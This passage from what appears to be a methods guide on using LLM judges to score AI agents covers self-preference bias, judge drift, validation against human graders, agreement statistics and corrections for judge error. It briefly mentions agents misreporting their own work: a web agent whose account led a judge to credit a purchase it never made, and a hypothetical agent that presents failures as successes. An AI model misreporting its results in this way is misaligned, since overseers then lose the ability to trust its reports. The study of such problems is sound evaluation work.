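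Some self-preference may be ignorance instead of favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often preferred that answer to the better one too. On average, this effect explained 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated, and once it was accounted for, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

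Other recent studies disagree about how much self-preference remains. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after allowing for quality, although judges varied a lot. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so anonymising traces is unlikely to be enough. Self-preference is probably real for some judges and tasks, but smaller than raw comparisons suggest.

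o4-mini's two roles in MCP-Bench could add to each other. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for translation and then grade all three models' translations. Averaged over four language pairs, every model ranked itself first. The bias was larger when a model both wrote and graded the test than when it only wrote it. The main experiments used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, where each model's writing is especially distinctive, so the effect may be weaker for English tasks about weather and maps. People also inspected the MCP-Bench tasks.

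We can work out how much favouritism it would take to change the leaderboard. The highest-ranked agent from another company is Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.690, and the judged criteria make up three-quarters of the overall score. If the scaling divides by 10, an extra 0.03 points out of 10 on every criterion would explain gpt-oss-120b's lead over Gemini. Explaining o3's lead would take 0.33 points, and GPT-5's 0.79. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself 4 points too high, which corresponds to 0.4 on this scale. A bias of that size would explain the leads of gpt-oss-120b and o3, but not GPT-5's. The HealthBench figure comes from a different judge and benchmark, so it is only a rough guide to how large the bias might be here.

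Scoring the existing traces again with judges from two or three other companies would directly test whether o4-mini favours OpenAI agents. If the OpenAI agents lose more points than the others, it probably does. If every agent loses about the same, o4-mini is just more lenient than the other judges. The ablation can't test this because all three of its judges come from OpenAI. Testing whether the tasks themselves favour OpenAI models would require new tasks from a different author.

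### When the judge model changes

A score depends on the judge model as well as the agent. If a provider updates the judge model without changing its name, or an evaluator switches to a newer one, scores can change even though the agents haven't.

A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of MiniMax and found no significant change in accuracy from one to the next. Among the Qwen3 judges, going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, but on another dataset the 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than the smallest. Two judges with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes, so replacing one with the other may raise some agents' scores and lower others'.

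Evaluators should fix the exact version of the judge model. Wang, Zhang and Choi, for instance, used "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which is more precise than "GPT-4o". Evaluators also need to keep the prompt, the temperature or reasoning setting, and the program that extracts the scores the same. They can keep a copy of a judge with downloadable weights, but the provider decides how long a model such as o4-mini remains available.

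When an evaluator has to change judge models, the old and new judges should score the same traces while both are still available. Suppose the old judge averages 6.7 on 50 traces and the new one 6.1. Adding 0.6 to the new scores makes the averages match, but only if the gap is similar for every agent. If it is 0.2 for one agent and 1.0 for another, no single correction works for both, and the evaluator has to rescore all the old traces with the new judge, which is possible only if the traces were kept.

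## Checking the judge against human graders

When two judge models score the same traces differently, the evaluator needs people to grade some of those traces to find out which judge is more accurate.

### Choosing the runs and the graders

A random sample can contain too few of the runs that matter most, such as failures. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, 100 random runs include about ten failures. A judge that catches eight of those ten could have a true catch rate from 49% to 94% (a 95% interval). If it catches 40 out of 50, the range narrows to 67–89%. The evaluator should therefore pick runs from every agent, from easy and hard tasks, and from across the full range of the judge's scores. *Agent-ValueBench*, which tests how agents act when two values conflict, uses 100 runs in its human check, covering different model families, task difficulties and bands of the judge's scores.

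A sample like this has a different mix of runs from the benchmark, so the judge's error rate on the sample isn't its error rate on the whole benchmark. For *MultiVerse* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, researchers reviewed ten passes and ten failures from each of nine kinds of instruction. They warn that these 180 verdicts can't give the judge's overall error rate, which they estimated from a separate random sample.

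At least two people should grade each run, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts each labelled 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations. They received exactly what the judge received, including its instructions and the list of database changes. Giving graders the same input tests whether the judge applies the criteria as people would, but it can't show that the judge needed more evidence. In *MultiVerse*, the judge rejected two correct answers because the agent had given them earlier in the conversation and the judge read only the closing message. Graders with the same limited view might have rejected them too. The evaluator should give graders the full trace to test the whole pipeline.

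A judge's agreement with humans looks much higher when the graders can see its scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators who reviewed the judge's grading rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. When they scored the answers themselves, only 40% of their scores came within ten percentage points of the judge's. The human check in MCP-Bench resembles the first, easier test, because its annotators also rated scores they could see.

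The evaluator should measure how well people agree with each other before comparing the judge with them. In the business study, only 46.7% of pairs of human scores were within ten points of each other, so the judge's 40% is less bad than it looks. If two careful people often disagree, the rubric probably needs work, and no judge could match both of them. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, the judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria, but only one person graded each of the 100 runs, so we don't know whether a second person would have agreed more often.

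Once the evaluator has changed the judge's prompt to fix disagreements with human graders in a sample, that sample no longer gives a fair test. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) uses 51 web tasks for development and 300 for testing, split by task rather than by run. With a split by run, a fix based on one agent's attempt at a task could raise the judge's score on another agent's attempt at the same task.

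Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, refined a judge over 32 experiments on the same 140 labelled web runs. The finished judge wrongly passed 1% of the failed runs in that sample, but 8% in a second sample of 106 runs labelled by different annotators. Tuning may explain only part of the difference, because the rate for an older judge that they hadn't tuned also rose, from 45% to 60%.

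### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the human graders match. It can be high for a judge that misses most failures, as in these 100 invented verdicts:

| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass the run | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| People fail the run | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the human graders on 90 of the 100 runs (88 passes and 2 failures), but it misses 8 of the 10 runs that the humans failed. A program that passed every run without reading it would also agree with them on 90%.

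Balanced accuracy shows the problem because it gives passes and failures equal weight. The judge agrees with the human graders on 88 of the 90 runs they passed (97.8%) and two of the ten they failed (20%). These average to a balanced accuracy of 58.9%, compared with 50% for the program that passes everything.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each one passes runs:

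κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. People pass 90% of the runs and the judge passes 96%, so pₑ = 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.868. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.868)/(1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For scores on a longer scale, evaluators often use correlation. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of runs matches people's. It ignores any constant difference between their scores, so the evaluator should also report the average difference. In the business study, the correlation was 0.54 and the judge was 6.4 percentage points more lenient than people.

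Correlation also depends on whether the evaluator compares single runs or averages for each agent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how agents plan experiments, requires a correlation of at least 0.70 between human and judge scores after averaging three runs per model. Predictive reasoning, one of the skills it tests, met this threshold. On single runs, the judge's correlation with the two experts was 0.59 and 0.72. The experts' correlation with each other was 0.65, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but its score for a single run is still very noisy.

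Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, studied which measures predict whether a judge will rank agents correctly. They tested 30 judges (six methods, each with five models) on 931 phone-agent runs that people had labelled. Across the judges, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with how closely a judge's ranking of agents matched the human ranking. Precision, the share of runs passed by the judge that had succeeded, had a correlation of 0.00. A judge can get high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, so precision is a poor measure of how well it judges the other runs. These correlations may be somewhat too high because the measures and the rankings were calculated from the same 931 runs.

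The choice of judge carried over fairly well to new tasks. Wang and colleagues picked the best judge on five sources of tasks and tried it on a sixth, where it was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge for that source.

### RuVerBench

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark for testing how well LLM judges check rubric criteria. Each of its 2,458 criteria has a fixed piece of agent work and a human label of satisfied or not satisfied. Of these criteria, 1,615 apply to research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 apply to coding traces, which average 49,400 tokens.

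Hired annotators and a separate internal group each labelled every criterion. They agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.808, and Peng and colleagues rechecked every disagreement to settle the final label. Raw agreement is almost the same as in the invented table, but kappa is more than three times as high because 54% of the labels are "satisfied", so chance agreement is only about 50%. People marked 83% of the coding criteria satisfied, so a judge that marked every one satisfied would reach 83% raw agreement on them. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which they calculate for each of four categories of criteria and then average.

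They tested 18 models. This table shows six of them and the two groups of annotators:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding traces | Weakest coding category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 | Planning (83.7) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 | Planning (81.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | Tools (81.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | Task (86.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | Tools (72.1) |
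| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 | Tools (59.2) |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 | – |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 | – |

The human reference scores, 94.5 for reports and 90.5 for coding, are averages of the internal and hired annotators' scores. Gemini, the best judge on reports, slightly exceeds the reference there, and GPT-5.4, the best on coding, comes within about a point of it, but no single judge does both. On coding, GPT-5.4 scores about 3 points higher than the internal annotators and more than 5 points lower than the hired ones.

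The comparison slightly favours the human graders, because their labels helped determine the right answers. If both groups of graders made the same mistake, the final label would be wrong too, and a judge that graded the criterion correctly would be marked wrong. On the other hand, the highest score among 18 models is probably partly due to luck.

Even the judges that score best against human graders make plenty of mistakes. A judge that is wrong on one criterion in ten will average two mistakes on a rubric with 20 criteria.

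When grading reports, judges did worse on logic and facts than on format and numbers. For coding, Peng and colleagues say the main weak points are tool use and following system or project rules, because the judge has to track them across the whole trace. However, tool use was Gemini's best category. The figures for single categories are also uncertain. Tool use has about 92 criteria. If 17% of them are unsatisfied, as in coding overall, that is only about 16 criteria, and changing the verdict on one of those moves a judge's score for the category by about three points.

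### Two kinds of mistake

Peng and colleagues read the judges' mistakes and found two main types. In one, the judge accepts work that meets only part of a criterion. For example, a criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its F-test and its finding on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

In the other kind of mistake, the judge adds a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that described GitHub's filters for matching public code because the report didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard, which the criterion didn't require. The instructions for human annotators rule out both mistakes. They say to pass a criterion only if the work meets every mandatory condition, and not to add conditions. Evaluators could put the same two rules in the judge's prompt.

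Judges with similar scores often made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding traces and more permissive on reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. On average, any two of the three leading judges shared only 16% of their errors on reports and 21% on coding. If these are percentages of all the errors either judge made, two independent judges that were each wrong 10% of the time would share about 5%. The overlap is small enough for a panel to help, but several times what independent errors would produce. This fits Kohli's finding that judges from different companies tend to be wrong together.

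### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues tested three changes to the procedure with six judges on a fifth of the benchmark. This table shows the change in overall score on coding traces for four of those judges. The second and third columns are compared with the default prompt, the fourth with one criterion per call, and the last two with one vote.

| Judge | Strict prompt | Flexible prompt | Four criteria per call | Five votes | Nine votes |
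|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 | −31.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 | −26.0 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 | −23.0 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 | −15.7 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

The strict prompt told judges to reject anything implicit or incomplete, while the flexible prompt told them to accept equivalent wording. The strict prompt helped the two weakest judges most, raising GPT-OSS-120B's score by 8.5 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The evidence for this is mixed, because the strict prompt also lowered the score of Kimi, the strongest of the six judges, by 9.2 points. On reports, changing the prompt moved scores by at most 4 points.

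These numbers come from a small sample. The coding part has about 169 criteria, of which 18 concern planning. If 17% of those 18 are unsatisfied, that is only three criteria, and changing the verdict on one of them would move the overall score by about 4 points. Small differences between prompts could therefore come from one or two verdicts.

The losses from putting several criteria in one call are harder to dismiss, because every judge lost points on coding with four or five criteria per call. With five, GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points. On reports, the changes ranged from −6.5 to +2.3 points. The length of the coding traces may explain the coding losses, since the judge has to find evidence for each criterion in the same long record. Badly formatted replies may also contribute, because Peng and colleagues assigned a random verdict whenever they couldn't read one, and one bad reply could affect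 several criteria. These results are a reason to test MCP-Bench's practice of scoring six criteria in one call, although its judge reads a summarised trace and gives scores instead of yes/no verdicts.

Taking a majority vote of several reads helped a little. On reports, the gain was at most 1.2 points. On coding, most of the benefit came within three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On the roughly 20% of coding criteria that it usually got wrong, a single read was correct 10.5% of the time and a majority of five only 4.4%. *MultiVerse* found no improvement from majority voting in its own check.

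RuVerBench also leaves out the hardest criteria to judge. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date" information without a reference date. They also removed criteria that asked for a subjective preference or combined several independent conditions. This makes the human labels more reliable, but evaluators who keep such criteria in their rubrics should expect worse results. If a judge was right half the time on 6% of criteria and 90% of the time on the rest, it would be right 87.6% of the time overall.

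### Full marks for partial success

Graders for *Agent-ValueBench* used three levels instead of two: 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or ambiguous evidence, and 2 for clear success. Three psychologists scored the 100 runs without knowing the judge's scores or which model was acting. The judge gave the same score as people on 91.8% of the 1,080 rubric items. The average difference was 0.09 points, so nearly all disagreements were by a single point.

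The judge most often disagreed with people by giving 2 where they gave 1. Such over-crediting can change a ranking. Suppose one agent fully meets five of ten criteria and fails the other five, while another partly meets all ten. Both deserve 10 points out of 20. If the judge gives full marks to a quarter of the partial successes, the second agent gets 12.5 on average and the first still gets 10.

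Some of the gap may come from the instructions. The psychologists' scoring sheet required the lower score whenever the evidence was ambiguous, and a judge without that rule would tend to score higher. Randomness also contributes, since the judge's item scores matched exactly only 94.8% of the time when the researchers ran it five times on the same runs. The study doesn't report how often the psychologists agreed exactly with each other, so it is hard to know how close 91.8% is to the best possible result. The judge's total scores for each value had a correlation of 0.91 with the human totals.

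An evaluator can reduce over-crediting by splitting a criterion into parts, as in the rewrite of the Denver task, or by having the judge list what is missing before it gives full marks.

### Lenient and strict judges

Early judges of web agents were usually too lenient. In 2025, Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,302 web runs that experts had labelled. None had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. The judges often relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. In one run, the agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It found the cereal but never bought it, and the judge wrongly wrote that it had made the purchase.

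This leniency also distorted rankings. On the WebArena tasks, experts found that GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge put their success rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, which reversed their order.

Newer judges do better, but some of them reject too many successful runs. On the two samples described earlier, the judge built by Rosset and colleagues wrongly passed only 1% and 8% of failed runs, but it rejected about a third of the successful ones. With its error rates from the 140-run sample, the judge would report a success rate of about 35% for an agent that succeeded on half its tasks. Switching an older judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 similarly cut false passes from 45% to 10% but raised false rejections from 24% to 44%.

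Whether a judge more often rejects successes or accepts failures can depend on the model behind it. Wang and colleagues looked at phone-agent runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that they accepted. Other judges' errors are split fairly evenly. For *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, the judge was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. An evaluator therefore has to measure which way each judge errs.

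A judge can also be nearly as good as people at one question and much worse at another about the same run. For *OSWorld-Pro*, annotators labelled each step of a computer task, recording which subgoal it served, whether the subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. The table compares two people who labelled the runs independently with the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting:

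| Question | Kappa between people | Macro F1, people | Macro F1, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Completed? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Made progress? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |

People also agreed with each other less on progress and feasibility, but still far more than the judge agreed with them. The judge was too optimistic about feasibility, marking 5.1% of cases infeasible, compared with 15.3% for people. Without reasoning, the same model marked 9.7% infeasible, so reasoning made this error worse.

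### Why the percentages can't be ranked

How often a judge agrees with humans depends on what it is asked to decide, as well as on the judge itself. In *GDPval* (2025), a set of real professional tasks, graders chose the better of two pieces of work, and the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, graders marked individual criteria pass or fail, and the judge agreed with people 96.2% of the time, using an agreement measure taken from *GDPval*.

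| Study | What graders decided | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Which work is better | 66% | 71% |
| *MKA* | Pass or fail on a criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *iPrefBench* | Pass or fail on a criterion | 95.7% | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, best judge | Success or failure of a run | 90.9% | 88.4% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |

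The *GDPval* grader disagreed with experts on 34% of comparisons, slightly more than the 29% on which experts disagreed with each other. The *MKA* judge disagreed with people on 3.8% of criteria, compared with 0.2% between people. The *MKA* judge therefore had the higher agreement rate, but it was further from matching a human grader in relative terms, because its disagreement rate was many times the rate between people.

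Dividing the judge's agreement rate by the human agreement rate gives 93% for *GDPval* and 96% for *MKA*, but chance agreement inflates both ratios. Removing it lowers them to about 76% for *GDPval* and about 91% for *MKA*. Chance agreement is 57.6% for *MKA*. For *GDPval* we assume 50%, which would be correct if either piece of work were equally likely to win.

For phone agents, Wang and colleagues report that the best judge matched the final human labels 90.9% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88.4% of the time. This doesn't make the judge better than a person, because annotators had settled the final labels by discussing their disagreements, whereas the 88.4% compares one person's labels with another's. If each person matches the final label with probability a and their errors are independent, two people agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². For this to equal 88.4%,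 a has to be about 94%, which is higher than the judge's 90.9%.

A fairer method is to remove one human grader at a time and compare both that person and the judge with the remaining graders. If the comparison uses a majority, each run needs at least three human graders.

### When the human labels are wrong

Human graders miss things in long traces, so when they disagree with a judge, the judge may be correct. Rosset and colleagues had annotators grade runs without seeing the judge's verdict, then showed them the verdict and its reasons. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the run had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. Their agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

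These changes could be corrections, since the judge often identified a failure that the annotators had missed, but the annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation. The study can't distinguish between the two. That would require another grader to recheck the disputed runs without knowing which verdict came from the judge. Evaluators should therefore report the blind figure as the measure of agreement. The paper's claim that its judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is based on a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.53–0.57 between annotators, but the blind kappa is only 0.39.

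Adjudication, in which someone rechecks the disputed labels, removes many mistakes but misses those that both groups of graders make. In RuVerBench, it covered about 235 of the 2,458 criteria. If each group were wrong on 5% of criteria independently, both would be wrong on only about six, but an unclear criterion or a well-hidden error could easily mislead both. Rechecking runs where the judge disagrees with all the human graders can reveal these shared mistakes. However, every correction to those runs would favour the judge, so the recheck should also include a random sample of runs where the judge and the human graders agreed.

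Expert graders help when the task needs specialist knowledge, but they don't always agree. The graders for *GDPval* worked in the relevant occupations and spent over an hour on each comparison, yet agreed only 71% of the time. Careful experts can also disagree because they define success differently. Using their own guidelines, Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts for AgentRewardBench had labelled successful, and counted eight as failures. The evaluator should write down what counts as success before grading starts.

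A third reply to the objection is to rely on measured outcomes instead of opinions. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents a calculator that returned a wrong number on about 15% of calls, and recorded the right number each time. Nobody has to judge whether the tool or the final answer was wrong, but someone still has to decide what to call the agent's behaviour. Some agents silently replaced the wrong number with the right one, and an automatic check that looked for a repeated calculation recorded no verification in these runs. Human reviewers often disagreed with that check's labels (kappa = 0.29).

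Automatic checks can also be too rigid, like the one that rejected an average price of 400.75. Lù and colleagues found that the official rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the web runs that experts considered successful.

Outcomes can also show whether human labels are useful despite their mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with four different sources of reward and measured how often it then completed a set of easy tasks. Accuracy here means agreement with human labels:

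| Source of reward | Accuracy | Tasks completed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen judge | 88.8% | 39.9% |

The sources that agreed more with people produced better agents, which suggests that the labels captured something real. Four sources are too few to establish a general pattern, and the rule-based checker had an advantage because it also scored the final test.

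Some qualities, such as the tone of a reply to a customer, may have no outcome to measure. If experts still disagree about a run after discussing it, the evaluator can exclude it from the judge's accuracy figure, but should report the number of excluded runs and how the judge scored them.

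## Reporting results from an imperfect judge

Human grades show how often a judge is wrong about individual runs. A published benchmark score averages many runs, so readers also need to know how far off that average could be and whether one agent is really ahead of another.

### Tasks, runs and reads

Apart from the judge's stable error, a benchmark score varies for three reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, so a different set of tasks would give a different average. An agent does better on some attempts at a task than on others. And the judge may score the same attempt differently on each read. If the standard deviations of these effects are σ_T, σ_R and σ_E, the standard error of an average over n tasks, with m runs per task and K reads per run, is:

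SE = √(σ_T²/n + σ_R²/(nm) + σ_E²/(nmK))

More tasks shrink all three terms, more runs shrink the last two, and more reads shrink only the last. Here are the results for illustrative standard deviations of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Design | Agent runs | Reads | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 tasks, one run each, one read | 104 | 104 | 0.0225 |
| 104 tasks, one run each, five reads | 104 | 520 | 0.0220 |
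| 104 tasks, five runs each, one read per run | 520 | 520 | 0.0202 |
| 520 tasks, one run each, one read | 520 | 520 | 0.0100 |

MCP-Bench uses the second design. On these numbers, its four extra reads per run cut the standard error by only 2%, and unlimited reads would cut it to 0.0219.

The last two designs cost more because the agent has to run 520 times. If the set of tasks is fixed, the most economical number of reads per run is (σ_E/σ_R) × √(cost of a run/cost of a read). With these standard deviations, five reads per run are the best choice only if a run costs 100 times as much as a read, and one is enough if a run costs four times as much.

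Real measurements mostly support this. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) asked three chat systems questions about office documents, collected three sets of responses from each, and graded each set three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between sets of responses as between gradings of the same set, so they recommend collecting more responses. They graded by majority vote of three judges, which probably varied less than a single judge would. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times and attributed 60.5% of the variance in its quality index to whether the agent passed a formal check of the final state. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 53.9% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration.

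But more runs add little when a model's scores barely vary between them. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) estimated almost no variance between repeated MT-Bench answers from Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. An evaluator can check for this with a pilot of, say, 20 tasks, with three runs per task and three judge reads per run, then use the measured standard deviations in the formula.

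### Comparing two agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of that effect. Suppose the agents' underlying scores on each task have a correlation of 0.8. With one run and one read, the standard error of the difference is 0.0199, compared with 0.0318 if each agent had its own 104 tasks.

This changes how the budget should be spent, because differences between tasks now matter less and randomness in the agents' runs matters more. Having the judge read each run five times lowers the standard error from 0.0199 to 0.0189, but running each agent five times per task lowers it to 0.0142. A lead of 0.03 is 1.5 standard errors with one run per task and 2.1 with five, which passes the usual 95% test.

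More tasks can't settle every comparison, though. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks, separating each model from its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its replies into actions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, rankings of model-scaffold combinations had a reliability of 0.94–0.99, but rankings of the models themselves had only 0.15–0.84. Even unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most benchmarks included only two or three scaffolds. A leaderboard that uses one scaffold supports the claim that a model did best in that scaffold, but not that it is the best model.

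### Intervals from resampled tasks

When a judge reads one run five times, the five scores aren't independent, because they all grade the same attempt at the same task. If the agent happened to start badly, all five scores reflect it. Treating MCP-Bench's 520 reads per agent as independent would give a standard error of about 0.0100 on the illustrative numbers, less than half the correct 0.0220.

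The same mistake would have made the results of Shaik and colleagues look much more precise. GPT-5.5 scored 59.35% on their expert questions, with a 95% interval of ±1.11 points based on the three sets of responses. Treating all nine gradings as independent would have shrunk the interval to about ±0.3 points. Even the wider interval reflects only the variation between repeated answers to the same 120 questions, not how the score might change with different questions.

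To include the choice of tasks, an evaluator can resample whole tasks, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Average the reads within each run, then the runs within each task.
2. Draw 104 tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for both agents.
3. Calculate the difference between the agents' averages.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

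Wang and colleagues, who studied judges of phone agents, resampled separately within each of their six task sources, so every resample kept the original mix. The same precaution would suit MCP-Bench, whose tasks need one, two or three servers.

The bootstrap is less trustworthy on small benchmarks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using it with fewer than 100 tasks and offers a free program, evalstats, that selects a method based on the sample size and type of score. The program does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 tasks.

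None of these intervals covers the judge's stable error, so they can be misleading. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, Arawjo's simulations produced false positives most often when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that such a judge has little random error, so even a slight bias towards one agent becomes statistically significant.

### Correcting a yes/no judge

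If the judge gives pass or fail verdicts and the evaluator knows its error rates, the evaluator can correct the average. Sensitivity (s) is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and specificity (c) is the share of failed runs that it fails. If θ is the true success rate, the judge passes sθ correctly and (1 − c)(1 − θ) by mistake. The observed pass rate p is therefore:

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ) = θ(s + c − 1) + (1 − c)

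Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

If the observed rate is 70%, the sensitivity is 0.95 and the specificity is 0.80, the estimated true rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%. The formula comes from medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

This judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones. It would report 35% for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, and 87.5% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. The judge in effect multiplies true differences between agents by the denominator, known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.75, so a true gap of 70 points appears as 52.5.

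The correction also stretches the uncertainty, since it divides the error in p by J. The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels, which adds more. For 104 tasks with one run each, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Method | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 70.0% | 61–79% |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 66.7% | 55–78% |
| Corrected, 100 successes and 100 failures labelled | 66.7% | 54–79% |
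| Corrected, 20 successes and 20 failures labelled | 66.7% | 50–83% |

These figures omit the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add. The raw score has the narrowest interval, but it's centred on the wrong number. With only 40 labels, the corrected interval would still be about ±12 points even if the judge scored an unlimited number of tasks.

If people graded all 104 runs, the interval would be about 58–76%, narrower than the corrected one that used 200 human labels. For one agent on a small benchmark, human grading may therefore be the better use of the labels. The correction is more useful when the judge scores thousands of runs, provided the judge is accurate enough. On chat comparisons from Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough for correction to beat using the same labels for direct human grading. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate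 enough on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark.

### When error rates differ between agents

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for all 20 agents works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every agent's runs. It requires fewer human labels than grading every run, which would take 2,080.

Suppose agents A and B both succeed 66.7% of the time, but B describes its failures as successes more convincingly, so the judge's specificity is 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B. The judge then passes 70.0% of A's runs and 76.7% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both pass rates using A's error rates, the estimated success rates are 66.7% for A and 75.6% for B. The correction widens B's false lead from 6.7 to 8.9 points.

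Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions that had known answers, and Mistral Large judged them. Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points:

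| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a large, statistically significant lead to the wrong model. Using separate error rates avoided that mistake but produced an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, a method explained below, identified the right winner but overestimated its lead. When J is this low, the best solution is to use a better judge or more human grading.

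Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. This check can't guarantee that models can safely share a correction. On maths questions, the interval included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 ahead.

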